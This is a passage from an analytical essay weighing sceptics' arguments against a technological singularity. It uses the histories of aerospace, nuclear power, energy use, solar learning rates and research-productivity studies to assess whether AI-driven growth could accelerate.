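People have also gone back to the Moon, though not yet to its surface. In April 2026 Artemis II took four astronauts around it, the first to make the trip since Apollo (Lada, *When will NASA launch Artemis III*, 2026). NASA (2026) plans to test landers in Earth orbit in 2027 and to land a crew in 2028. China is aiming for 2030. Geo News' *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026) says outside experts doubt NASA's date. They have some reason to, since SpaceX's lander was originally due in 2024. Both landers also depend on transferring supercold fuel between spacecraft in orbit, which nobody had yet done as of May (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III*, 2026).

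### Slower aircraft, better air travel

Airliners are no faster than in 1970, but they are much safer and use less fuel per passenger. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett calculated that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk per kilometre fell even further, because the average flight got longer. New jets used about 45% less fuel per passenger-kilometre in 2014 than in 1968, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation, and airlines now fill more of their seats. Passenger numbers have grown from about 310 million a year in 1970 to about 5 billion.

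Scaruffi writes that the bullet train is probably the only vehicle to have made long journeys significantly faster in the last fifty years. That is true of top speeds, but billions of people now fly who would once have gone by car or ship, or stayed at home. Judging aviation only by top speed misses most of its growth, as does judging processors only by clock rate.

### Hall's reply to Nordmann

J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, replied to Nordmann in Foresight Institute's *What Singularity?* He agreed that ordinary life had changed little since the 1950s, but blamed opposition to new technology. In his view, for everyone working on progress there is now someone trying to stop it to save the planet. He argued that products that have to reach consumers are the easiest to attack, while computing met little resistance and advanced greatly. Hall has also linked the slowdown to stagnant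 energy use.

Meanwhile, science continued to progress. Hall thought this had built up "pent-up knowledge" that could bring huge advances almost overnight if attitudes changed or a more ambitious country, such as China, put it to use.

Opposition explains the American ban on supersonic flight, but it explains much less about Concorde's fuel bills or the end of Apollo, which Congress cut mainly to save money. Rockets improved again when SpaceX found a cheaper way to build them and plenty of satellites to launch, without any great change in public attitudes. Hall's explanation also implies that AI could stall if enough people turned against it, so it is less reassuring about AI than he may have intended.

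### Aerospace in 1972 and AI in 2024

Two members of LessWrong discussed the comparison with AI in 2024. One recalled that in 1961 the writer G. Harry Stine had extended the trend in travel speeds since 1820 and projected that people would travel faster than light by 1982. Most people did not expect that, within a few years of 1972, the Moon flights would stop and the United States would cancel both its supersonic airliner and its nuclear rocket.

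The other member replied that a technology has a practical limit as well as a theoretical one. Concorde worked, but few people would pay so much to save a few hours. This member expected far greater returns from AI, and thought some developers would pursue it even without them. The first member agreed, calling Concorde "a pyramid that was built even though it wasn't efficient". He had raised aerospace only as an example of where the same kind of reasoning about rapid progress would have failed.

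Their exchange suggests a test for AI: whether the next step is worth its price. Supersonic flight failed this test because each increase in speed was worth less to passengers and cost more. Doubling an airliner's speed cuts a seven-hour flight by three and a half hours, but doubling it again saves only another hour and three quarters. Nobody has a similar formula for the value of more intelligence. Anthropic's revenue has been growing faster than its spending on computing, so customers seem to have found the recent steps worth paying for, though one disappointing step could change that.

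Apollo is the more worrying precedent because of its scale. NASA's budget peaked in 1966 at about 0.7% of American economic output, then fell by about two thirds in nine years, after adjusting for inflation. Capital spending on AI is now about 0.8% of world economic output. AI companies have paying customers, which Apollo never had, but they also depend on investors, who can withdraw funding faster than Congress can.

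The aerospace analogy is least convincing on the strongest part of Good's argument, that machines could help design better machines. A faster airliner does not help engineers design the next one, whereas AI already writes software that makes AI chips more productive. If that help becomes large enough, each step could make the next one easier, which has no equivalent in aerospace.

Even a close repeat of the aerospace stall might not last until 2100. Launch costs stagnated for about twenty years, and the gap between Moon landings will be 56 years if NASA keeps to its schedule. A pause in AI that began in 2030 would end around 2050 if it lasted as long as the stagnation in launch costs, and in 2086 if it lasted as long as the gap between Moon landings.

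## Nuclear power and energy use per person

J. Storrs Hall, who blamed opposition to technology for the slowdown that Nordmann described, also explains it in terms of energy. In his Next Big Idea Club summary of *Where Is My Flying Car?*, he argues that each American got about 2% more energy every year from George Washington's time until the 1970s. Then the growth stopped, and so did much of the improvement in everyday life. Nuclear power could have continued the trend, but American reactors became too expensive to build.

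### Hall's energy curve

Hall calls the trend the Henry Adams Curve, after a historian who noticed how fast coal use was growing in the 19th century. To test his idea, Hall collected science fiction predictions from the 1950s and 1960s and compared how far each had come true with how much energy it needed. According to The Hub's account of the book, pocket telephones and video calls arrived, but lunar bases and flying cars did not.

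The table shows average energy use per person in kilowatts, counting all the energy in fuels, including what power stations and engines waste. The American figures for 2007 and 2025 come from totals in *The 250-year history of U.S. energy consumption* (US Energy Information Administration, 2026). The world figures for 1950 and 2025 are based on the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). The other figures are approximate.

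| Year | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 7.4 | 1.3 |
| 1979 | 11.7 | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 11.5 | 2.0 |
| 2007 | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| 2025 | 9.4 | 2.3 |

The average American now uses about a fifth less energy than in 1979. Had use per person kept growing by 2% a year, it would now be 29 kilowatts. The table uses the method the EIA adopted in 2023, which counts less energy for each unit of wind, solar and hydroelectric power than the old one did and so makes the fall slightly larger. World energy use per person stayed flat for about twenty years and then rose again, mostly because China industrialised.

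The break in the 1970s is real, but the two centuries of steady growth before it appear only if wood is left out. American households once burned so much wood that, with it included, energy use per person was already above 3 kilowatts in 1850 and grew fairly little before 1900. Hall excludes wood because nearly all of it was burned for heat and did no mechanical work. That is reasonable, but it means that the useful result matters more than the amount of fuel burned, and by that standard the years since 1979 look much better.

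### Doing more with the same energy

In 1973, the American economy used about 14,000 British thermal units (Btu) of energy for each dollar of output, measured in 2009 dollars. By 2014 it used 6,170, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *EIA* (2015). Output per person roughly doubled over that period, while energy use per person fell. The Energy Institute reports that world energy demand has grown sixfold over the past 75 years and the world economy 14-fold.

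Part of the energy saving came from more efficient machines. About two thirds of the world's energy supply still ends up as waste heat, so there was plenty to save. An electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol car, so switching lowers energy use without anybody driving less. Rich countries also shifted from making steel towards services such as medicine and software, which need less energy per dollar. Some of the saving is only apparent, because factories in Asia now use energy to make goods that Americans import.

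Hall replies that efficiency had always improved, by about 2% a year on top of the growth in energy use, and that the largest gains came in the 18th century with better steam engines. So efficiency alone does not explain why energy use levelled off when it did. The oil shocks of the 1970s explain the timing better. They made energy expensive, and people who had bought more of it every year began to economise.

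Hall's comparison of predictions has a similar weakness. Flying cars need a lot of energy, but they also need places to land, safe pilots and neighbours who tolerate the noise. The pattern he found would appear even if energy were only one of several obstacles. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Promethean Backlash* (2022) presents his chart as a result of rich democracies turning against powerful technology. On that reading, flat energy use is as much a symptom of stagnation as a cause.

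### The cost of a reactor

Nuclear power is the sceptics' best example from energy, because reactors became more expensive to build even as engineers gained experience. Most studies compare "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction, as if the plant were built in one night.

The next table gives costs per kilowatt of capacity. The American, South Korean and Japanese figures are overnight costs in 2010 dollars from Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* The French figures are estimates from Grubler (2012), in *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*, converted from 1998 francs at the rate he uses. They include interest, so they are not strictly comparable with the rest.

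| Country | Early reactors | Later reactors | Most recent in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $1,000 (1960s) | up to $11,000 (finished after 1979) | $7,730 (Vogtle 3 and 4) |
| France | $1,000 (begun 1971) | $1,700 (begun from 1979) | $2,200–2,700 (begun from 1984) |
| South Korea | $3,500 (begun 1972) | $1,690 (begun 1997) | $1,760–2,060 (begun 2008–2013) |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 (1970s) | $2,200–5,700 (1980s to 2004) | – |

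Vogtle 3 and 4, in Georgia, are the only reactors that American companies have both started and finished this century. They cost about $35 billion. France's newest reactor, Flamanville 3, cost more than $10,000 per kilowatt before interest, according to the French state auditors.

Nuclear construction costs in China, by contrast, have halved since 2000, according to *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025). China's first large plant, which used imported French technology, cost about $5,180 per kilowatt, and the latest Chinese design costs about $1,300. Liu and colleagues credit standard designs, steady policy and, above all, replacing imported parts with Chinese ones at about half the price.

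### Why costs rose

Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, chose France because conditions for building reactors there were about as favourable as they could be. A single state utility built 58 reactors in a few standard series, under stable rules and with almost no effective opposition. Official records gave total spending for each year but not the cost of each reactor, so Grubler used a model to find the reactor costs that best fitted the yearly totals, given construction dates and the usual pattern of spending over a project.

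Grubler found that the cost per kilowatt had risen about 2.5-fold before the last series of reactors and nearly threefold when that series was included, even after leaving out one especially expensive reactor. Average construction times doubled from 63 to 126 months. He attributed most of the cost increase to redesigns. The utility wanted larger reactors, French manufacturers wanted to replace American components with their own, and the state research agency wanted a wholly French design. He thought safety improvements had probably contributed little.

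Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, objected that researchers had drawn general conclusions from two countries. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built, and concluded that there was "no inherent cost escalation trend associated with nuclear technology". In America, reactors under construction during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones. Costs rose less elsewhere, and in South Korea they fell.

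Grubler and two colleagues answered within weeks. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, argued that leaving out interest hides much of the problem. The effect is easy to calculate. If a builder spends money evenly over *T* years at an interest rate *r*, interest multiplies the cost by

(e^(rT) − 1) / (rT).

At 8% interest, a plant that takes 5 years to build costs 23% more than its overnight price, and one that takes 15 years costs 93% more. Overnight costs exclude this interest, so they understate how much total costs rise when delays get longer.

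The reply also pointed out that costs had risen in nearly every country in the data since the 1970s. South Korea was the only exception, and its figures came from the national utility without an independent audit. American utilities had made 40% of their cancellations before the Three Mile Island accident.

The construction costs of French reactors remain in dispute. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* used an official audit published in 2012 and found that earlier studies had exaggerated the rise in costs, and that costs fell with experience among reactors of the same size and type. Koomey and his co-authors say the audit left out €10 billion of engineering and other construction costs.

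Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) made the most detailed study of the causes in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. They found that costs across 107 American plants had more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity. They also looked for progress within particular designs, but in three of the four most common designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

In a comparison of 61 cost items for one standard plant in 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the cost increase, even though the reactor was the same. Construction workers were unable to work productively for about three quarters of their hours, often because they were waiting for materials, tools or another crew.

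Finally, they examined why the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, rose in cost from 1976 to 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspections interrupting the work, about 30% to research and redesign (including a steel shell five times as thick), and the rest to worsening performance on site. These categories overlap, since many redesigns were partly for safety. The building is only 3–4% of a plant's cost.

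Regulation made American reactors more expensive. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to comply with a new one. But costs also rose in France, which had no similar regulatory upheaval. The Chinese and South Korean figures suggest that a country can avoid the rise by building one design repeatedly, though Eash-Gates and colleagues note that independently verified data from both countries are largely missing. On balance, some countries seem to have lost the ability to build reactors cheaply because of how they organised construction, not because of reactor physics.

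### Solar panels and batteries

While reactors became more expensive, solar panels and batteries became much cheaper. Researchers compare such trends using a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. If cost is proportional to x^(−b), where x is everything produced so far, then

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b).

In 1976 a solar panel cost about $130 per watt in today's money, and the world had installed roughly 0.3 megawatts. By the end of 2025 it had installed nearly 3 million megawatts, and panels cost around 10 cents per watt outside the United States. Output had therefore doubled about 23 times while the price fell 1,300-fold:

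1,300^(−1/23) ≈ 0.73.

Each doubling cut the price by about 27%. Studies that fit a line through all the years usually find 20–25%, which is probably a better guide to the future because Chinese factories had recently been making more panels than they could sell at a profit.

Lithium-ion batteries have a learning rate of about 20%, meaning their cost falls by about 20% each time cumulative production doubles. A battery pack cost well over $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 and about $110 in late 2025. Eash-Gates and colleagues put the learning rate of American nuclear power at −115%, which means each doubling multiplied the cost by 2.15.

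Koomey, Hultman and Grubler think the difference comes from where the work happens. Workers build each reactor largely on site, over many years, and the next crew may learn little from their mistakes. A solar panel factory makes millions of nearly identical panels and can improve the process every week. Chips are made in factories, like solar panels, so reactors are a poor guide to how chips will develop.

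Solar generation grew by 30% in 2025, according to the Energy Institute, and supplied 8.7% of the world's electricity, almost as much as nuclear power (8.8%). GreentechLead's *Global Energy Demand Growth Slows in 2025* (2026), a summary of IEA figures, puts the increase at 600 terawatt-hours, or an average of 68 gigawatts. That is more than twice the capacity of all the AI data centres operating at the end of that year. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so a data centre that relies on them needs batteries or another source of power.

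### What AI has done to demand

American electricity use hardly grew for about fifteen years before the AI boom. It is now rising, and generation reached a record in 2025. OK Energy Today's *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (2026) attributes this to homes, businesses and factories as well as data centres. World electricity demand rose by 3%, while total energy demand rose by 1.7%.

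So far, AI has barely changed how much energy Americans use in total, though it has had more effect on which kinds they use. Total use was 96 quadrillion Btu in 2025, below the record of 99 set in 2007. The quarterly forecasts in Rigzone's *EIA Sees USA Energy Demand Dropping in 2026, Rising in 2027* (2026) add up to 95.8 for 2026 and 97.0 for 2027.

AI companies have also revived interest in nuclear power. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. The reactor closed in 2019, and its owner planned to restart it in 2027. Google made a similar agreement in 2025 for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, with a restart planned for 2029. The two reactors have a combined capacity of about 1.4 gigawatts, less than Microsoft's Wisconsin data centre alone should draw in 2028. Google and Amazon have backed small reactors with new designs, but these will supply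 little power before the 2030s. According to McKinsey, half of the reactors recently connected to the world's grids are in China.

### Whether explosive growth needs explosive energy

Some sceptics argue that the economy cannot grow explosively unless its energy supply does too. The Energy Institute's figures allow a rough estimate of how much energy that would take. Energy grew sixfold while the economy grew 14-fold, so a 1% increase in output went with an increase in energy of about

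ln 6 / ln 14 ≈ 0.68%.

Suppose AI raised world economic growth to 30% a year, ten times its recent rate. If the old relationship between economic growth and energy use held, energy use would grow by about 20% a year. It would increase sixfold in ten years, as much as it did in the past 75.

Solar power has been growing faster than that, but it would have to keep doing so after it became the main source of energy. It could not grow much faster, because a panel takes roughly a year to produce the energy used to make it. An economy that ran on solar panels might double its energy supply every year or two, but not every month. This is a serious objection to forecasts in which factories and cities multiply within weeks of the first superhuman AI.

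The lack of growth in energy use per person is a weaker objection to a singularity in Vinge's sense, which requires technology to change too fast to predict but does not require a larger physical economy. Producing new proofs, drug designs and programs takes little energy apart from what AI data centres use, which is still a very small share of the world's electricity. American energy use per person has fallen since 1979, while computing has improved more than almost any other technology.

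Vinding raises a different limit, on energy efficiency. Electric pumps and motors are already about 90% efficient, so a perfect motor would do only about 11% more work with the same electricity. The best solar panels already convert more than 40% of the light that reaches them. Future inventions therefore can't improve the efficiency of these technologies as much as earlier ones did.

Vinding is right about those machines, but other processes could become much more efficient. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, a perfect heat pump would deliver about 293/10 ≈ 29 units of heat for each unit of electricity, while real ones deliver about four. Crushing rock, a large part of the work of mining, is only about 1% efficient, and a typical field turns about 0.1% of the sunlight it receives into food.

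Efficiency is also a poor guide to price. The efficiency of ordinary solar panels has risen less than threefold since 1976, while their price has fallen 1,300-fold, almost entirely because of cheaper materials and better factories. People can also make far more machines even if the efficiency of each one is limited.

Sceptics can draw a better argument about AI from Hall's own account. He observed that computing kept advancing because it needed so little energy, but AI now needs a lot. Its chips are made in factories, like solar panels, but crews have to build data centres, substations and transmission lines one site at a time, much as they build reactors. Delays and rising costs are more likely in this construction than in chip production.

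## Rising research effort and the claim that innovation is slowing

Sceptics chose rockets and reactors as examples because progress in them had stalled, but someone else could choose solar panels as a counterexample. The fourth premise would be much stronger if innovation had slowed generally, and several researchers have tried to measure whether it has.

### Innovations per person

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Huebner (2005), a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre, started from a published list of 8,583 important events in the history of science and technology. He took the 7,198 that happened after the Dark Ages and divided the number in each year by the world's population. A smooth curve through the results peaks in 1873. On that curve, the rate would fall below three events a year per billion people, the highest rate of the Dark Ages, by 2024. He concluded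 that technology was approaching an economic limit, beyond which further advances would not be worth their cost. He estimated that humanity had come 85% of the way to this limit by 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038.

The early peak depends on dividing the number of developments by population. Huebner's formula implies about 21 important developments in 1873, 41 in 1980 and 23 in 2024, so total innovation kept rising for a century after the supposed peak. The fall after 1980 is based on about twenty years of data, from the period historians find hardest to judge.

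Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argued that the decline was in the share of the world's people who produce innovations. Huebner had partly anticipated this by also counting American patents per American resident, because many people live in poor countries with growing populations and little research. That rate peaked in 1916 and then declined, with an upswing in the 1990s.

The rate kept rising, and Bailey's *Creative Accounting* (2005) pointed out that by 1999 it was back to 75% of its 1915 level. In the late 2010s Americans received roughly 450–500 patents a year per million people, more than in 1916. Huebner's second measure therefore no longer supports him, but it doesn't prove the opposite. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* notes that patent laws changed a lot over the period. A patent may also be easier to get now.

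Bailey also called the list of events subjective, but the Adam Smith Institute reports a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's index and the counts in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. Murray's counts stop at 1950, though, because he thought it too soon to judge anything later, so this agreement can't confirm a recent decline.

The futurist John Smart raised a different problem in a New Scientist report, which Arthur Magazine's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005) reprinted. He thought innovation increasingly happens unseen, inside computers. Huebner answered that an innovation too obscure for historians of technology to notice is probably a minor one. That answer seems hasty, because thousands of small improvements to chip manufacturing would each be minor by this standard, yet together they changed the world.

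Huebner's second explanation for his data was that people were approaching the limits of the human brain. He listed AI among the inventions that might speed up innovation again. If he was right about the brain, his figures are a reason to expect more from AI.

### Milestones and S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, collected 302 turning points from scientists and reference works. The events range from the Big Bang to the Internet. He grouped them into 28 milestones, which come closer and closer together in time. Kurzweil used the same data as evidence for a singularity, but Modis drew the opposite conclusion in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012).

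Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important, so

change = constant / years until the next milestone.

The wait between the cluster around 1950 (DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy) and the Internet in 1995 was 45 years, so the change is 1/45, or about 0.022, if the constant is 1. He fitted an exponential and a bell curve to these values. With the bell curve, the total change follows an S-curve, which starts like an exponential but levels off. The exponential and the bell curve fitted the past about equally well, apart from the latest point, but they gave very different forecasts.

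| Milestone after the Internet | Bell curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 |
| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 |

If milestones had followed the exponential trend, they would have come every six days by 2022. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, observed that none of the five milestones had appeared and took this to confirm that change was about to slow.

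A year later, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted the arrival of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet. AI arrived ten years earlier than his bell curve had forecast and 14 years later than the exponential had, so the bell curve was still somewhat closer. After a new fit, he expects the next milestone in 2050–2052 and longer gaps between milestones after that.

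The curve depends heavily on who chooses the milestones. Somebody who dated AI's arrival to 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests, would get a different one. Modis admits that people remember recent events better than distant ones, which could by itself make milestones seem to crowd together, but he says only the last six or so, from the Renaissance onward, have much effect on the fit. Forgotten events are less of a problem over such a short period, but six points are very few for forecasting when a curve will turn.

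His other S-curve forecasts have a mixed record. In the late 1980s he correctly forecast that AIDS would level off at just over 2% of American deaths. But in a 2012 chapter he expected Internet use outside America and the European Union to pause at about 33% of the population. It did not pause, and about three quarters of the world's people are now online. He also expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold before the end of Moore's law. Nvidia's largest GPU of 2012 had about 7 billion transistors, and the H100 had 80 billion ten years later. He is right that exponential growth always ends, but forecasters can rarely tell from early data where it will stop.

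### Gordon's special century

The economist Robert Gordon used productivity to measure the slowdown in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He found that American output per hour of work grew by 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.6% a year from 1970 to 2014. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, fell more sharply, from 1.9% a year between 1920 and 1970 to 0.6% between 1970 and 1994. It rose to 1.0% during the Internet boom of the next decade, then fell to 0.4% from 2004 to 2014.

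Gordon's explanation is that the century before 1970 produced inventions that could be made only once, such as sanitation, electricity and air travel. Scientific American's *Despite What You Might Think, Major Technological Changes Are Coming More Slowly* summarises his view but adds that computing power was an exception and kept growing exponentially after 1970. Gordon's figures are therefore good evidence that fast computing progress need not make the whole economy grow faster, but they aren't evidence that computing will stall.

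Total factor productivity may also be a poor measure of innovation. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the American figure fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose 38-fold. Italy's figure was lower in 2019 than in 1970. Wikipedia replaced encyclopaedias that people had paid for, so a better product reduced measured output. These are real faults, but they affected earlier decades too. For example, the statistics of 1940 did not capture the full value of antibiotics.

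American output per hour has recently grown faster than Gordon expected. He forecast growth of 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040, but it has been about 2% a year since 2019, and was between 2% and 3% in both 2024 and 2025. That is still no faster than during the Internet boom, which faded after ten years, and it is too early to say how much AI has contributed.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

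The most influential evidence on research effort comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Nobody has a head count of chip researchers, so the team estimated one. They added up research spending by Intel and other companies that make chips or chip-making equipment, and divided it by the earnings of highly skilled workers. This gave an "effective" number of researchers for each year. They then used a simple identity:

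growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity.

Transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady growth rate of 35% a year in continuous terms. If the number of researchers rose 18-fold while growth stayed the same, each researcher's contribution must have fallen to an eighteenth of its initial level.

Guzey and colleagues object that this depends on measuring progress in percentages. Chips gained far more transistors in 2014 than in 1971. If an "idea" is whatever adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. This is a fair criticism of the paper's title, and Bloom and colleagues themselves suggest that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be more accurate. But forecasts of a singularity depend on exponential growth, so percentages are the right measure here.

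A more damaging point is that the big chip companies do a lot of research that has nothing to do with transistors. When Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate the share related to semiconductors and counted only that, research effort rose eightfold. Guzey and colleagues show that further assumptions, such as the most talented engineers moving to software, could remove the rest of the increase. But they don't believe this happened, and they think it extremely unlikely that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant.

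So chip progress did get harder, but the doubling continued for all 43 years because companies kept paying for more research. The 18-fold figure implies that each two-year doubling took about 14% more research than the one before:

18^(2/43) ≈ 1.14.

Suppose that chips now double in performance every two years, that each doubling keeps taking 14% more work than the last, and that the number of researchers stops growing. The next doubling would take about 2.3 years and the one after that 2.6. By 2100 a doubling would take nearly 13 years. Chips would still have doubled about 14 times by then, a gain of more than 10,000-fold, if physical limits allowed it. Progress would be severely slower than the unbroken trend, which would give 37 doublings, but it would not stop. Keeping to that trend would require about 145 times as much research by 2100, and there are not enough people to supply that.

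Chips are an unusually favourable case. At the pace Bloom and colleagues measured, research effort on chips doubled about every ten years, and each decade brought a gain of more than 30-fold. For the American economy as a whole, they found that research effort has to double every 13 years just to keep growth steady. If total factor productivity grows by around 1% a year, it rises by about 14% over those 13 years. That figure shares the faults of the productivity statistics, a problem that The Conversation's *No, we aren't running out of new ideas* also raises. Even so, the gap between 30-fold and 14% is large enough to suggest that rapid progress in computing spreads to other technology only slowly.

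Research in any one field gets harder, but people can start new fields, and studies of single fields can't measure how much that helps. Nicholas Bloom said in an interview that individual areas obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new ones appear to make up for it. AI accelerators were one such new area for computing.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

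David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) uses these findings in a careful philosophical argument against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it could then improve itself fast enough, for long enough, to become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. Even a doubling every two years would take twenty years to produce a thousandfold gain, and most of the theories he criticises need faster growth.

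He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He thinks chips fit the same pattern and cites the 18-fold figure. He argues that good ideas would become harder to find for AI researchers too, because the difficulty comes from the problem, whoever is working on it.

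Thorstad is right that a better fisherman does not restock the pond. But diminishing returns slow the feedback loop much less than one might expect, at least for chips. Solomonoff's speed explosion only requires each doubling to need less than twice the design work of the one before, and the data on chips put the figure at 1.14. The whole series then takes

2 / (1 − 1.14/2) ≈ 4.7 years

instead of four. Thorstad warns that even mild diminishing returns compound over many cycles of improvement. They do, but in this model the researchers' speed compounds much faster. He also acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns.

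His argument from bottlenecks, which is Amdahl's law applied to research, is harder to answer. If a tenth of each two-year chip cycle is spent building factories and waiting for wafers, which faster thinking does not shorten, then each doubling would take at least about ten weeks. Growth would be extremely fast by present standards but would never become infinite. If half of the cycle were fixed, a doubling would take at least a year. In practice a new chip factory takes several years to build, so a hardware explosion within months looks very unlikely.

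Thorstad adds that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He invites believers in a singularity to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially.

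In 2025 the research group METR proposed measuring AI by the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that it can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, or about 3.3-fold a year. Training compute grew roughly fivefold a year, so Thorstad is right that the gains have grown more slowly than the inputs. But the gains were still exponential, and a tool that can do a week's work instead of an hour's is more useful by any ordinary standard. This does not settle whether task length measures intelligence.

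### People, ideas and the growth of the world economy

Vinding does not expect economic growth rates to rise far above today's, because most long-range forecasts by economists show growth declining, research has become less productive, and Moore's law is ending. He answers the objection that progress might come from software by arguing that software seems to have improved largely because hardware did. He regards the few economists who expect a growth explosion, such as Robin Hanson, as outliers.

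Economists' forecasts deserve some weight, but they mostly extend the trends of recent decades, and growth accelerated enormously over a longer period. The most interesting reply to the sceptics explains both why growth accelerated and why the acceleration stopped.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an equation that fitted past estimates of the world's population very well, and jokingly predicted from it that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The world's population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion. Thorstad cites the equation as a warning against extrapolating a rapid trend. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, asks why the equation worked for so long.

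For most of history, more food meant more people, and more people meant more inventors, whose inventions produced more food. As the population grew, its growth sped up. In Alexander's simplified version, the population starts at 100 million in the year 1 and takes 1,000 years to double. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the population becomes infinite before the year 2000. Solomonoff's speed explosion follows the same arithmetic, but with processors instead of people.

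The world economy followed a similar path, taking less and less time to double until about 1960. That acceleration ended because people began to have fewer children as they became richer. Machines replaced some of the missing workers, but as Alexander puts it, "tractors can't invent things". On this account, slower population growth "cancelled" the singularity that past trends pointed to, without any technology having to reach its limits.

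David Roodman put the longer trend into a statistical model in 2020, while working for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He fitted it to estimates of world output over 12,000 years. At its core is a simple rule:

growth rate = c × (size of the economy)^B,

with random shocks added. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, so each doubling of the economy makes it grow nearly 1.5 times as fast. Growth of this kind reaches infinity after 1/(B × growth rate) years. Roodman's median date was 2047. He did not think output could really become infinite, and took the result as a sign that the economy was unstable over the long run.

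Vinding objects that the model fits recent history badly. Roodman's own chart shows growth almost always near the top of the model's predicted range from 1600 to 1970, but always near the bottom from 1980 to 2019, and generally lower as time went on. Under the model's rule, the economy would have needed to grow by about 6.5% a year in 2019, more than twice its actual rate, to reach infinity in 2047. Starting from 2025's growth rate of about 3.3% moves the date to about 2080, and even that assumes that growth starts accelerating again.

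Vinding's objection is sound, and population explains why the errors in Roodman's model all go in one direction. The model has a single variable, the size of the economy, and assumes that a richer world always innovates faster. That was roughly true while growing wealth led to a larger population, but since about 1960 it has led to higher incomes instead.

Contrary to Alexander's account, the number of researchers did not stop growing in 1960. It rose steeply, as Bloom and colleagues show, because a larger share of people went into research. But because each advance takes more work than the last, a steadily growing number of researchers produces only steady growth. For growth to accelerate, research effort must grow faster and faster. People can't supply that for long, since populations are levelling off and the share who do research can't rise forever. Without some new source of researchers,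 growth should eventually slow further, as Gordon and Vinding expect.

AI could be that source. Alexander argues that it would let people turn money into researchers again, because a richer world could build more AI, which would do more research and make the world richer still. The AI would have to do nearly all of the research, since any work that still required people would hold back the rest, but it would not need to be much more intelligent than a person. Alexander calls his argument very speculative and expects some other bottleneck to appear eventually.

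World growth shows no sign of this loop so far. The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2026 that the world economy had grown by about 3.3% in 2025 and would grow about as fast in 2026. At that rate it doubles every 21 years, compared with about every 15 years in the 1960s. AI would have to bring growth back to nearly 5% a year, and then keep raising it, before anyone could say the old acceleration had resumed.

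## Progress without better chips

An AI that did research could try to improve its own software without new factories or power lines. Muehlhauser (2012) argued for an intelligence explosion without assuming that Moore's law would continue. On this view, a singularity could come from better programs on existing machines, even if the sceptics are right that chips will stagnate.

### Hardware waiting for software

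Solomonoff, Vinge and others had argued that computers as powerful as a brain would become cheap within a few decades, and that software for human-level AI would follow soon after. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) considered what would happen if the software took much longer.

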